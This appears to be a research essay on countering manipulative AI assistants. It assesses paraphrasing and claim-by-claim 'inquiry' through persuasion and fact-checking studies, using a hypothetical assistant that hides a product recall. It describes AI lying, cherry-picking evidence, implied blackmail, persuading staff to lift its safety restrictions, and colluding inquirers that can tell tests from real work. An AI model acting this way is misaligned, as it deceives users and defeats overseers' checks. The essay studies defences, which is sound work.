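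The problem may be growing. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer model made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the 2025 experiments, which used the same persuasion prompt. The comparison wasn't controlled, but the change of model is the most obvious explanation.

### Similar arguments in four formats

Another approach is to keep the arguments roughly constant and vary their presentation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, did this in two American experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion in one of four formats:

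- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's background and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation that argued the case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which encouraged people to find their own reasons to change their minds.

To check that the arguments matched, the researchers had GPT-4o summarize each text in one sentence and then compared embeddings. The full texts clustered by format, while the summaries largely overlapped.

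The formats typically moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation had a clear advantage. Only the motivational interview on immigration had no significant effect. GPT-4 supplied no new information or arguments in that format.

This fits the idea that a message's arguments matter more than their presentation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The experiments could have missed a difference of about 1 point, which would be a quarter or more of the total effect. GPT-4 also wrote every version, so all four formats may have shared the fluent, reasonable tone that a paraphraser would try to remove.

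The finding on conversation also conflicts with the larger 2025 experiments, in which a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Those conversations could run to ten turns, which left room for more claims, but that may not fully explain the difference.

### Sounding sure

The best evidence that wording matters concerns how confident a message sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers to factual questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In the experiments that varied the wording, 179 people saw explanations that began with some version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The explanations came in three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and the level of confidence, and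 the longest were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

People trusted an answer much more when the model wrote that it was sure. They also trusted it more when the explanation was longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, where 0.5 is guessing.

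A paraphraser that cut padding might therefore remove some unearned trust. But the long explanations also contained reasons, which a faithful paraphrase has to keep. Phrases like "I am sure" can be useful too, because they state the adviser's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged a model's reliability more accurately in the cases where its wording matched the probability it assigned to its answer. Deleting such phrases would protect the pump buyer from an assistant that bluffs, but it would also hide an honest assistant's doubts.

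Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, report a similar hint from a quiz that paid people for correct answers. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a cash incentive tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. When steered towards a wrong answer, people followed Claude 45.7% of the time and the human 35.4%. Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and an exploratory analysis linked these words to 1.4 points of Claude's overall lead of about 8 percentage points.

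A paraphraser can easily remove such words, but they may only be a marker for something else in Claude's writing. The contest with expert debaters is also evidence against their importance, because the AI used fewer of them than its human rivals and still won.

### From opinions to actions

A manipulator often wants a signature or a purchase more than a change of opinion. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that measured both opinions and actions. Frontier models tried to get people to put their own names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition.

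In the first experiment, the instruction to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions. But the two raised signing by similar amounts, about 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. Across conditions, the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was only 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, though 15 and 8 conditions are too few to rule out a moderate link.

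The second experiment compared eight strategies, and all of them worked. The last column of this table is a prediction about paraphrasing, which the researchers didn't test.

| What the model did | Rise in signing (percentage points) | Likely result of a faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Chose freely among all the strategies below | 23.7 | Loses some strategies, keeps the rest |
| Helped the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 | Survives |
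| Led the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 | Survives, since each step is a request |
| Used vivid imagery and a sense of injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 | Loses much of its force |
| Described the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 | Disappears if the paraphraser may drop remarks about the reader |
| Asked the person to imagine regretting not acting | 16.2 to 20.6 | Disappears if the paraphraser treats it as an emotional appeal |
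| Explained what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 | Survives |
| Gave facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 | Survives |

These results weaken the case that claims drive all AI influence, but they give little support for paraphrasing as a defence. The two most effective single strategies, planning and pledging, work through questions and requests. A question such as "When could you do this today?" makes no factual claim, but it is part of the message's content, so a paraphraser that deleted it would change more than the wording.

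Even the weakest strategy, which relied on facts, raised signing by 16.2 points. If a paraphraser could reduce the most effective strategy to that level, about two-thirds of its effect would remain. Paraphrasing might reduce the effect further, because the fact-based conversations also had a style that it could remove.

Some facts do move people to act. In another experiment from the study with expert debaters, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. The AI raised the share of the bonus that participants gave by 21.3 percentage points compared with a control group, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 points.

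Buying the pump is probably more like forming an opinion than signing a petition. The effects on signing were concentrated among people who already supported the cause and needed a push. A buyer who has to choose a pump only needs to decide which one, so claims about the pumps should matter more than motivation. Pressure to act could matter more for a buyer who might otherwise wait or buy nothing.

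### Outside the survey

The experiments on opinions and petitions paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

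Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point in the covert group and 21 points after the open conversation. The subject came up in conversation for only 60% of the covert group, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. If the chatbot had no effect on the other 40%, it moved the opinions of those it reached by about 0.06 standard deviations, only a sixth as much as the open conversation did.

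A chatbot that has to wait for an opening gets little chance to persuade anyone, whatever its style, so a paraphraser would have little to remove. The pump buyer, by contrast, raises the subject and wants a full answer. People who ask an AI for advice on a decision are probably more like the group that had the open conversation.

Effects on opinion also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from their contests between AI and human persuaders five to ten months later, and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This helps a buyer less than a voter, because a hospital persuaded to buy pumps will still own them after the effect fades.

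### An experiment with a paraphraser

None of these experiments put a paraphraser between a persuasive model and its reader. One that did would need at least three groups of people, all facing the same decision with something real at stake, such as choosing a product to keep. The original group would read a manipulative assistant's messages unchanged. The paraphrase group would read faithful paraphrases of those messages, and the honest group would read complete and truthful advice in the same neutral style. The average confidence of these groups in the promoted product would estimate B(s, r), B(s, n) and B(t, n) from the earlier equation, and the share of the damage due to style would be:

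[B(s, r) − B(s, n)] / [B(s, r) − B(t, n)]

For the pump buyer, that share is about 14%.

In a live conversation, people may reply differently to a neutral message, which changes the assistant's next answer, so the two groups no longer receive the same content. Researchers could run the experiment once with single messages, which keeps the content fixed, and once with live chats, which would show what an operator could expect in practice. Everyone should wait equally long for each message, because a paraphraser adds a delay. Another group could read messages that a second system had reworded with the rhetoric left in, to show whether rewording itself has an effect.

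The researchers would also have to confirm that the paraphrases kept the claims, by counting the claims before and after and asking people to compare the texts. This looks feasible. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) used GPT-4o to rephrase arguments with more or less emotion, and people rated the similarity of content at 4.5 out of 5 on average.

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth finding. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, belief shifts in the group without warnings had a standard deviation of 25 points. With that much spread, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about this many people in each:

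n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / d²

Detecting a 12-point difference, the size of the effect Smith and colleagues found for their warnings, requires about 70 people per group. Detecting a 3-point difference requires about 1,100 per group, or 3,300 across the three main groups. A second round should use an assistant that has learned to work around the paraphraser.

Testing with language models instead of human readers would be cheaper but would probably understate how much a paraphraser helps. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people who had reported whether a reply in an online debate changed their view. Assertive language swayed the people more than the models, and the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals.

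## How does inquiry work, and which claims does it expose?

A perfect paraphraser would still leave the pump buyer believing that 1 pump in 500 fails in a year. Inquiry goes after the claim itself. Dassanayake and colleagues give the general idea but no detailed procedure, so an operator would have to work out five steps:

1. Split the message into separate claims.
2. Choose the load-bearing ones.
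3. Ask the assistant to support them.
4. Check the support.
5. Pass, block or annotate each claim.

### Splitting the message and choosing claims

Apart from the compliment, the pump message splits into a recommendation, a failure rate, a set-up time and a remark about delay. Each claim has to make sense alone, because nobody can check "1 in 500 fails" without knowing which product it describes. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split AI answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts into such claims. The model replaced pronouns with names and restored dates, causes and comparisons that the splitting had cut off.

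A checker may also accept claims less readily when it sees them one at a time. When Niwa and colleagues also showed their checkers the full answer, one small open model accepted 93% of claims, up from 54%, even though it was told to judge only the claim in question. The other small models also accepted more claims. The acceptance rates of the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, changed much less.

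The main reason to question only some claims is the cost of checking them. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that checking AI-written false articles with an AI agent cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating them. In the Japanese study, only a quarter of the claims directly answered the user's question, and most of the others gave related information. An inquirer that questioned only the direct answers would avoid about three-quarters of the work.

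Direct answers also seem harder to check. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested judged them less accurately than supplementary claims, by 4 to 12 percentage points, though the gap was statistically significant for only three models. A supplementary claim such as "Pump A's alarm meets the current standard" doesn't directly answer the question of which pump to buy, but it might still determine the buyer's choice. A better test of a claim's importance is whether the buyer would choose differently if it were false. To apply that test, the inquirer has to know what the buyer asked and why.

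### Asking the model is not checking the evidence

The third and fourth steps are easy to confuse. If the inquirer asks where the failure rate comes from and the assistant cites a manufacturer's report, the citation is another claim from the assistant. The inquirer has to open the report to check that claim.

Testimony can still be useful. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) showed this by borrowing cross-examination from the courtroom. One model, the examiner, questioned another about a claim the second had made. It could ask follow-up questions over several rounds before ruling the claim correct or incorrect. It had no documents to consult, so it looked for contradictions. In one case, the second model had claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, but when the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, it answered Hymenaeus.

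The researchers tried this with GPT-3, ChatGPT and the small model LLaMA-7B on four sets of general-knowledge questions. They ran each examination three times and took the majority verdict. Depending on the models and questions, the method caught 71% to 84% of the false claims, and 79% to 88% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking the model "Are you sure?" caught only 14% to 38% of the false claims.

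Cross-examination tends to fail when a model's errors are consistent with each other. One model wrote that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six vertices and eight faces). When asked for the number of vertices, it again answered eight, so the question exposed no contradiction. A deliberate liar can be just as consistent. The pump assistant, for example, could avoid contradicting itself by repeating "1 in 500".

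Cohen and colleagues also had models write false answers on purpose, and examiners rejected 76% to 99% of them by majority verdict. This is limited evidence about lying, because during questioning the models were told only to answer questions about the claim, not to defend it. A model with a reason to defend its claim could be rejected less often, and might even persuade the examiner that the claim is true.

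Documents give the inquirer evidence the assistant doesn't control. Niwa and colleagues measured how much documents help by asking models to label each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight and runs from 0 to 1. Random guessing scores 0.313.

| What the model received with the claim | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
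|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.549 | 0.600 |
| The passage that settles the claim | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| Extracts from up to ten web pages | 0.700 | 0.705 |

The last row is closest to a real search, but it is still easier than one because the researchers made sure the extracts included every passage their human annotators had relied on.

### Choosing the inquirer

If the inquirer is another copy of the assistant, it is at least as capable as the assistant, and the two can share all their knowledge. In the 2023 experiments, ChatGPT detected its own false claims about as well as it detected LLaMA-7B's, so a model can catch its own mistakes. But a copy that judges answers from memory will repeat any error it shares with the assistant, and if the assistant has a hidden goal, the copy may have it too. Dassanayake and colleagues would test such an inquirer on a separate set of examples to confirm that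 it is doing its best, but the results are reassuring only if the copy can't tell the tests from real work.

A weaker, trusted model is less likely to collude, but it may not know enough to question the assistant well. Cohen and colleagues never had a weaker model examine a stronger one, so their results don't settle this.

The Japanese study suggests that a weaker model could be good enough if it doesn't have to search for the evidence. When given the passage that settled a claim, four small open models (8 to 12 billion parameters) scored 0.69 to 0.75, almost as high as the commercial models. When they had to find the relevant passage among several pages, they scored 0.46 to 0.62, well below the commercial models' 0.70. A trusted inquirer should therefore do best where the operator can give it the right document, such as the pump's test report.

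### How accurate automated checking is

Recent accuracy figures depend heavily on whether the checker has to find its own evidence. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's checker, which combines the answers of three models, on 29,320 claims, each with a source document supplied. Its balanced accuracy was 79.5%, level with the best published system. This measure averages the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught. Two of the three models, used alone, each accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones.

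Those two models were much more reliable when they agreed. For a fifth of the claims, both gave a high-confidence rating of "supported", and they were right 98.7% of the time. An operator could accept such claims with little further checking and examine the rest more closely.

Checkers that search for evidence do worse. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues compared nine methods on four sets of claims. The best accuracy was about 71% on claims from the open web, 70% on scientific claims, 62% on climate claims from social media and 45% on another set of climate claims. Most of these methods used older or smaller models, so stronger systems would probably score higher.

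Finding evidence was the main difficulty. Replacing the retrieved documents with the right ones raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 percentage points. Bad evidence could also lower accuracy. On the social media claims, retrieved documents made the larger Llama model 19 points less accurate than it was with the claim alone, and a frontier model also did worse with retrieved evidence.

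Accuracy on ready-made claims also doesn't show that a model can do the whole job of fact-checking. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports large discrepancies between models' accuracy in judging claims and their performance across extraction, search and verdict together. If the hospital or the operator can give the inquirer in the pump case the files, its task is much easier than that of a shopper's inquirer, which has to search the open web for reviews of a new product.

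### Attacks by content

An assistant can also read a falsehood and pass it on in good faith. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that this is a security problem and that existing defences miss it. Those defences mostly look for hidden commands in the documents an AI agent reads, such as an instruction to ignore its user and send money to a stranger. But an attacker can use a false claim instead, such as a website that offers airline tickets for £100 and falsely promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent looking for cheap tickets may buy them, and a filter for hidden commands would not catch the false promise because it isn't a command.

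Schlichtkrull concludes that agents have to corroborate what they read, and proposes a procedure much like inquiry. The agent decides which claims are worth checking, searches for evidence, examines how trustworthy the sources are, decides what to believe and explains the decision to the user. Examining sources is a useful addition to the five steps above, because a claim that pump A rarely fails deserves less weight if its only support comes from the company that sells the pump.

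In his experiment, 19 models acted as research agents and decided whether to include a misleading document in a summary for a user. The 60 documents covered subjects such as charities, health and finance. On average, the models passed on nearly 90% of them. Adding a sentence that refuted the document cut this to about 39%, adding a warning about the source cut it to about 15%, and adding both cut it to about 5%.

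These reductions show what good evidence can do once an agent has it. Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings himself, so the agents didn't have to find them. All the documents were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. In practice, corroboration would be less reliable. He cites results from 2024 in which the best fact-checking systems judged only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly, and he warns that attackers can plant false evidence where such systems will look.

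The pump buyer's assistant can answer every question sincerely, cite a real source and still be wrong. An inquirer that treats any real citation as proof would accept the false claim.

### What removing false claims achieves

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) offers the best available estimate of how much less persuasive a misleading assistant would be if inquiry removed most of its false claims. In four experiments with 3,996 American adults, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again.

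The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The researchers allowed the model to invent evidence in the first two, but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the third. A separate model with web access rated the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those below 40 as clearly false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Clearly false claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
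|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.55 points | 10.98 points |

The instruction cut the misleading AI's effect by more than 60%, while the AI that argued against the theories remained about as persuasive as before. An operator would want the same result from inquiry, but the experiment tested an instruction to the model, not questioning by a second system.

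Part of the reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't try to promote the theory. These made up 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory accurately. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. Where the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect. Inquiry wouldn't make an assistant change sides, so a cut of about a third is probably a better guide to what inquiry could achieve. Even that is rough, because the model may have declined to argue for the least defensible theories, which would leave the more plausible ones in the comparison.

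True statements explain much of the remaining effect. Costello and colleagues describe the model as emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points under the accuracy instruction and by 11.5 points without it. An inquirer that checked these claims one by one would have to pass nearly all of them.

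Inquiry might also work better than the instruction. The instructed model made almost as many checkable claims as before (12.0 per conversation in the third experiment, compared with 12.6 in the second), so it seems to have replaced false claims with true ones. An inquirer that blocked the false claims would instead leave gaps in the argument.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The new instructions also removed the permission to invent evidence, so either change could have caused the improvement. The researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. The researchers label all results from the third experiment exploratory because they didn't preregister it.

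The fourth experiment, which again allowed the AI to invent evidence, used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points with 40.7% of its claims false, Grok 4 by 20.9 points with 82.1% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 88.6% false. Claude was at least as persuasive as Grok and Gemini, though its share of false claims was about half theirs. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. The false beliefs only weakly affected what people said they would post on social media, but that offers little reassurance about the pump buyer, because a purchase is more private than a post.

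One result bears on whether to block a false claim or annotate it. After the misleading conversations, participants learned that the AI might have deceived them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. With standard GPT-4o, this lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below its starting level. Silently blocking a claim gives the reader no such warning. An annotation such as "the assistant gave 1 in 500, but the test report gives 1 in 50" corrects the number and warns the buyer that the assistant may be unreliable. The researchers didn't test short annotations, which are a much weaker treatment than a whole conversation that exposes a deception.

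### How small error rates add up

Inquiry has to judge many claims, so even a fairly accurate inquirer will often make a mistake somewhere. In the second experiment, a conversation contained about 35 claims of all kinds, of which 12.6 were relevant and concrete enough to check. At the false share of 22.8%, about three of the 12.6 would be false. Suppose an inquirer catches each false claim 80% of the time and wrongly blocks 5% of true ones. If its errors are independent, the chance of catching all three false claims is:

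0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

At least one false claim therefore reaches the reader in about half of all conversations. The inquirer also blocks about one true claim every two conversations (0.05 × 9.6 = 0.48 per conversation).

These error rates are invented and somewhat optimistic. The table compares them with the rates of the two single models that Hobbs and Hinson tested. The last row applies both sets of rates to a mostly accurate adviser with 4.5% of its claims false, the same share as standard GPT-4o when it argued against the theories.

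| Result | Invented rates (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 5%) | Tested models (catch 67%, wrongly block 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching all three false claims | 51% | 30% |
| True claims blocked per misleading conversation | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Share of blocked claims that are true, misleading adviser | 17% | 34% |
| Share of blocked claims that are true, mostly accurate adviser | 57% | 78% |

The last row is the most problematic for inquiry. When an adviser is usually right, most of the claims the inquirer blocks are true, because there are few false ones to catch. An operator can reduce the damage by questioning only the claims the advice depends on, or by flagging doubtful claims instead of removing them.

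Errors may not be independent, though. If all three false claims rest on the same planted web page, an inquirer will catch all of them or miss all of them, depending on whether it trusts the page. With an 80% catch rate, the chance of catching all three could then be as high as 80%, but the chance of missing all three would rise from under 1% to 20%.

### When a claim fails

A claim that the assistant can't support may be a guess rather than a lie. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, run at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly in the firm's test of factual knowledge. Questioning would expose a guess of "1 in 500" just as it would expose an invented figure, but until then the guess would mislead the buyer just as badly.

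Some true claims also fail inquiry because there is no accessible evidence for them. Professional annotators in the Japanese study had about nine web pages per claim and still couldn't settle 29% of the claims. An inquirer that blocked everything it couldn't confirm would remove all of those claims, while one that blocked only what the evidence contradicted would let through any fabrication that nobody had written about. For many such claims, it is sensible for the inquirer to note that it found no evidence either way.

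A single failure can be weak evidence of deceit. Suppose that 50 of an assistant's 1,000 claims are lies. 80% of the lies fail inquiry, and so do 20% of the other claims, because of wrong guesses, missing evidence and checking errors. Then 40 lies and 190 other claims fail, so a system that treated every failure as proof of deceit would be wrong about five times in six.

A long record of failed claims is more informative, particularly if the operator notes whom each one would have helped. Random guesses should favour pump B about as often as pump A, whereas an assistant that earns a commission on pump A would err mostly in pump A's favour. A lopsided record still wouldn't prove intent, since an assistant that had learned about pumps from the brochures of pump A's manufacturer would also favour pump A.

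## What does inquiry miss when every statement checks out?

An inquirer could carry out all five steps perfectly and still fail the pump buyer. Suppose it corrects the failure rate to 1 in 50 and confirms that nurses at one hospital set up pump A 40% faster. Everything the buyer reads is then true, but the buyer still doesn't know about the recall or the five hospitals that found no gain. True statements can do harm. Costello and colleagues found that an AI told to argue accurately still strengthened people's belief in conspiracy theories.

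### Noticing what is missing

Inquiry starts from the claims in a message, and the pump message doesn't mention the recall. An inquirer that doesn't already know about the recall has two ways to discover the omission. It can compare the message with other texts on the same subject, or it can treat the assistant's silence as a clue.

Misinformation researchers have tried to find omissions by comparing texts. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) introduces OmiGraph, a system that compares a news article with other coverage to infer what the article leaves out and why. In one case, the article omitted Chicago's official position on city policies and police autonomy, which the other coverage explained. The system in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) also writes the missing fact as a sentence, which would suit inquiry because the inquirer could pass it on to the buyer. Both methods work only if another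 available text contains the fact. They could use a recall notice, but they couldn't recover the five unpublished timings, which exist only in the assistant's files.

The most useful accuracy figures come from *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can spot news previews that are factually correct but misleading. A preview is the headline and picture shown on social media. It counts as misleading if it omits something that would substantially change a reader's impression of the event. Each model received both the preview and the full article, so it always had the missing information. Half of the 1,000 test previews were misleading.

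| Model | Misleading previews caught | Fair previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 42% | 5% |
| Same size, reasoning version | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 76% | 4% |
| Same size, reasoning version | 76% | 19% |
| 8-billion model trained for this task | 88% | 16% |

The small model missed more than half of the misleading previews even when it could compare them with the article. The reasoning versions wrongly flagged many more fair previews because they often treated harmless differences as misleading. Training helped a great deal, but an operator would still have to deal with false alarms. If 10% of messages were misleading, 38% of the trained model's flags would be correct, compared with 68% for the large model without reasoning.

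These were fairly easy cases. Li and colleagues kept only previews that two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, had labelled the same way, which removed the ambiguous ones. However, they tested only open models, and the best current models would probably do better.

An inquirer without the source is in a weaker position. In *RCMN* (2026), models analysed misleading public messages using the claim and some context, without the fuller evidence behind the reference answers. They could often work out how readers would interpret a message and what its author wanted. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, especially when it misled by omitting information. Such a model might still help choose which messages deserve a proper search.

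### What silence reveals

Economists have studied when a listener can learn from silence. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who knows several facts about a product's quality. He can hide any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom shows that in equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the buyer learns everything relevant.

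The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never gives a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product than the full facts would. The buyer knows how the salesman behaves, so the buyer's estimates are right on average. Since no estimate is too low and the average is right, none can be too high either. So when the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, the salesman can do no better than disclose everything.

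That result requires the buyer to be able to detect withholding. Milgrom describes this as an extreme assumption, since the buyer must in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why company managers withhold information whose release wouldn't affect the company's earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information, so they can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or nothing to report.

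*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple example in which a seller's test of a product is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but stays silent about a bad one. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller got a bad result or an inconclusive one, so a bad product looks somewhat better than it is.

The recall works in the same way. Suppose that 20% of pumps like pump A have had a recall, and that the assistant has the pump's safety record half the time, whether or not there was one. It reports a clean record whenever it has one and never reports a recall. If there was a recall, the assistant is always silent. If there wasn't, it is silent only when it lacks the record. The chance of a recall, given silence, is:

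0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

Silence therefore raises the chance of a recall from 20% to 33%, which is a reason to investigate but not to reject the pump. If the assistant had the record 90% of the time, silence would raise the chance to 71%. If it always had the record, silence would prove a recall. A log of the files the assistant has opened could therefore be very useful to an inquirer, even one who can't read the files.

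The calculation also assumes that the assistant always mentions good news. But an honest assistant might leave out a clean record because the buyer asked only which pump to choose. If an assistant always had the record but mentioned a clean one only half the time, its silence would again mean a 33% chance of a recall.

A direct question such as "Has the manufacturer ever recalled pump A?" removes that ambiguity, because an assistant with a clean record then has every reason to show it. But an assistant that is hiding a recall can answer, "I have no record of one." Milgrom's salesman can't fake evidence, but this assistant is lying about whether it has any. The inquirer needs the log or its own copy of the record to catch that lie.

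### True figures, false picture

The set-up time shows a different weakness. If the inquirer asks for evidence of the 40% gain, the assistant can produce a genuine hospital report, even though the mean gain across all six hospitals, counting "no gain" as zero, is less than 7%.

Selection can make a useless product look good. Suppose that pump A saves no time at all, but that chance differences between nurses and shifts give each hospital a 10% chance of recording a large gain. The chance that at least one of six hospitals records one is:

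1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

With 20 hospitals it would be 88%. An assistant that can choose from enough results will nearly always find a favourable one, and checking that result will confirm it.

Tarsney gives the example of a news channel that reports one crime after another by members of a particular group, suggesting that the group commits crimes unusually often. If every report is accurate, a fact-checker that reviews the stories separately has nothing to correct, because the false impression comes from the channel leaving out crimes by other people.

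Other misleading figures lack an explanation of how someone produced them. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) includes these invented examples:

- City spending on "administration" rose 20%, but mainly because the city had reclassified the budget category.
- Crime in a district rose 15%, but the police had started to count some incidents differently.
- A drug was effective in clinical trials, but the trial had 30 participants, lasted two weeks and had the manufacturer's funding.

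An inquirer can ask about definitions, counting methods, sample sizes and funding without knowing what is wrong with a figure. Asking "How many hospitals timed this task, and what did the others find?" would expose the problem with the pump figure if the assistant answered truthfully or the inquirer could check the files.

Disclosing everything isn't always practical, because a buyer can't read hundreds of results. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and in one equilibrium the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because they assume that no unreported fact is better than the worst reported one. To reason this way about the pump, the buyer would have to know that other timings exist.

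An inquirer has a similar problem when it can make only a few checks. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) studied a listener who can check only one of two facts before accepting or rejecting a request. To illustrate, suppose a pump has a reliability score and an ease-of-use score, each between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely. The pump is worth buying if the scores add up to at least 1. The assistant has both scores and always tries to make a sale.

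An inquirer that always checks reliability and accepts any score of at least 0.5 makes the wrong decision 25% of the time. If it instead lets the assistant choose which score to prove and requires a score of at least two-thirds, the error rate falls to about 17%. The higher threshold makes up for the assistant's freedom to pick the better score. The exact numbers depend on the made-up scores, but they suggest that an inquirer should require more from evidence the assistant selected than from evidence the inquirer chose to check.

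### Values, forecasts, promises and threats

Some statements can't be fully checked however good the files are, though often a part of them can be.

| Statement | What the inquirer can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety should come before price." | Whether pump A is actually safer | How much more to pay for safety |
| "Most hospitals nearby will use pump A within two years." | Current orders and the assistant's past forecasts | What the hospitals will do |
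| "The manufacturer will replace any pump that fails." | Whether the contract includes this | Whether the manufacturer will keep to it |
| "If you choose pump B, we'll end your discount on syringes." | Whether the seller controls the discount | Whether to give in |

Checking the threat could even help the manipulator, because a buyer who learns that it is genuine has more reason to comply. The same is true of a bribe. An inquirer could have a rule against passing on any threat or bribe, but it would then be acting as a filter, and its decision would not depend on proof.

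A system can also leave the threat implicit. Dassanayake and colleagues describe an AI that reveals to an employee that it has compromising information and separately indicates what it would like the employee to do. The employee infers the threat. Both statements may be true, and neither contains a promise or a threat for the inquirer to question.

Forecasts are easier to handle over time. The inquirer can require a probability for each one and record whether it comes true. If only 60% of the events the assistant calls 90% likely happen, later buyers can discount its confidence. The first buyer can't, because they have to buy before the outcome is known.

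Arguments about values are probably the hardest case for inquiry. Dassanayake and colleagues imagine an AI that persuades staff that its interests matter morally and so it deserves to be freed from its safety restrictions. The staff act in good faith, and no record can settle whether the AI is right. An inquirer that blocked every unsettled moral claim would also block "Safety should come before price." A more sensible rule might be to label value judgements as such and check any factual claims they depend on.

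### Long arguments

A message can also be too long to check in full, even if every statement in it is checkable. Suppose the assistant argues for pump A with a 40-step calculation of its cost over ten years, and only one step is wrong. An inquirer that checks five steps at random has a 12.5% chance of finding the mistake.

It can't reject every argument that might contain an error, either. If an honest assistant is 99% sure of each of 40 steps, and the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is only about 67%. The objection that there might be a mistake somewhere therefore applies to many honest arguments as well as dishonest ones.

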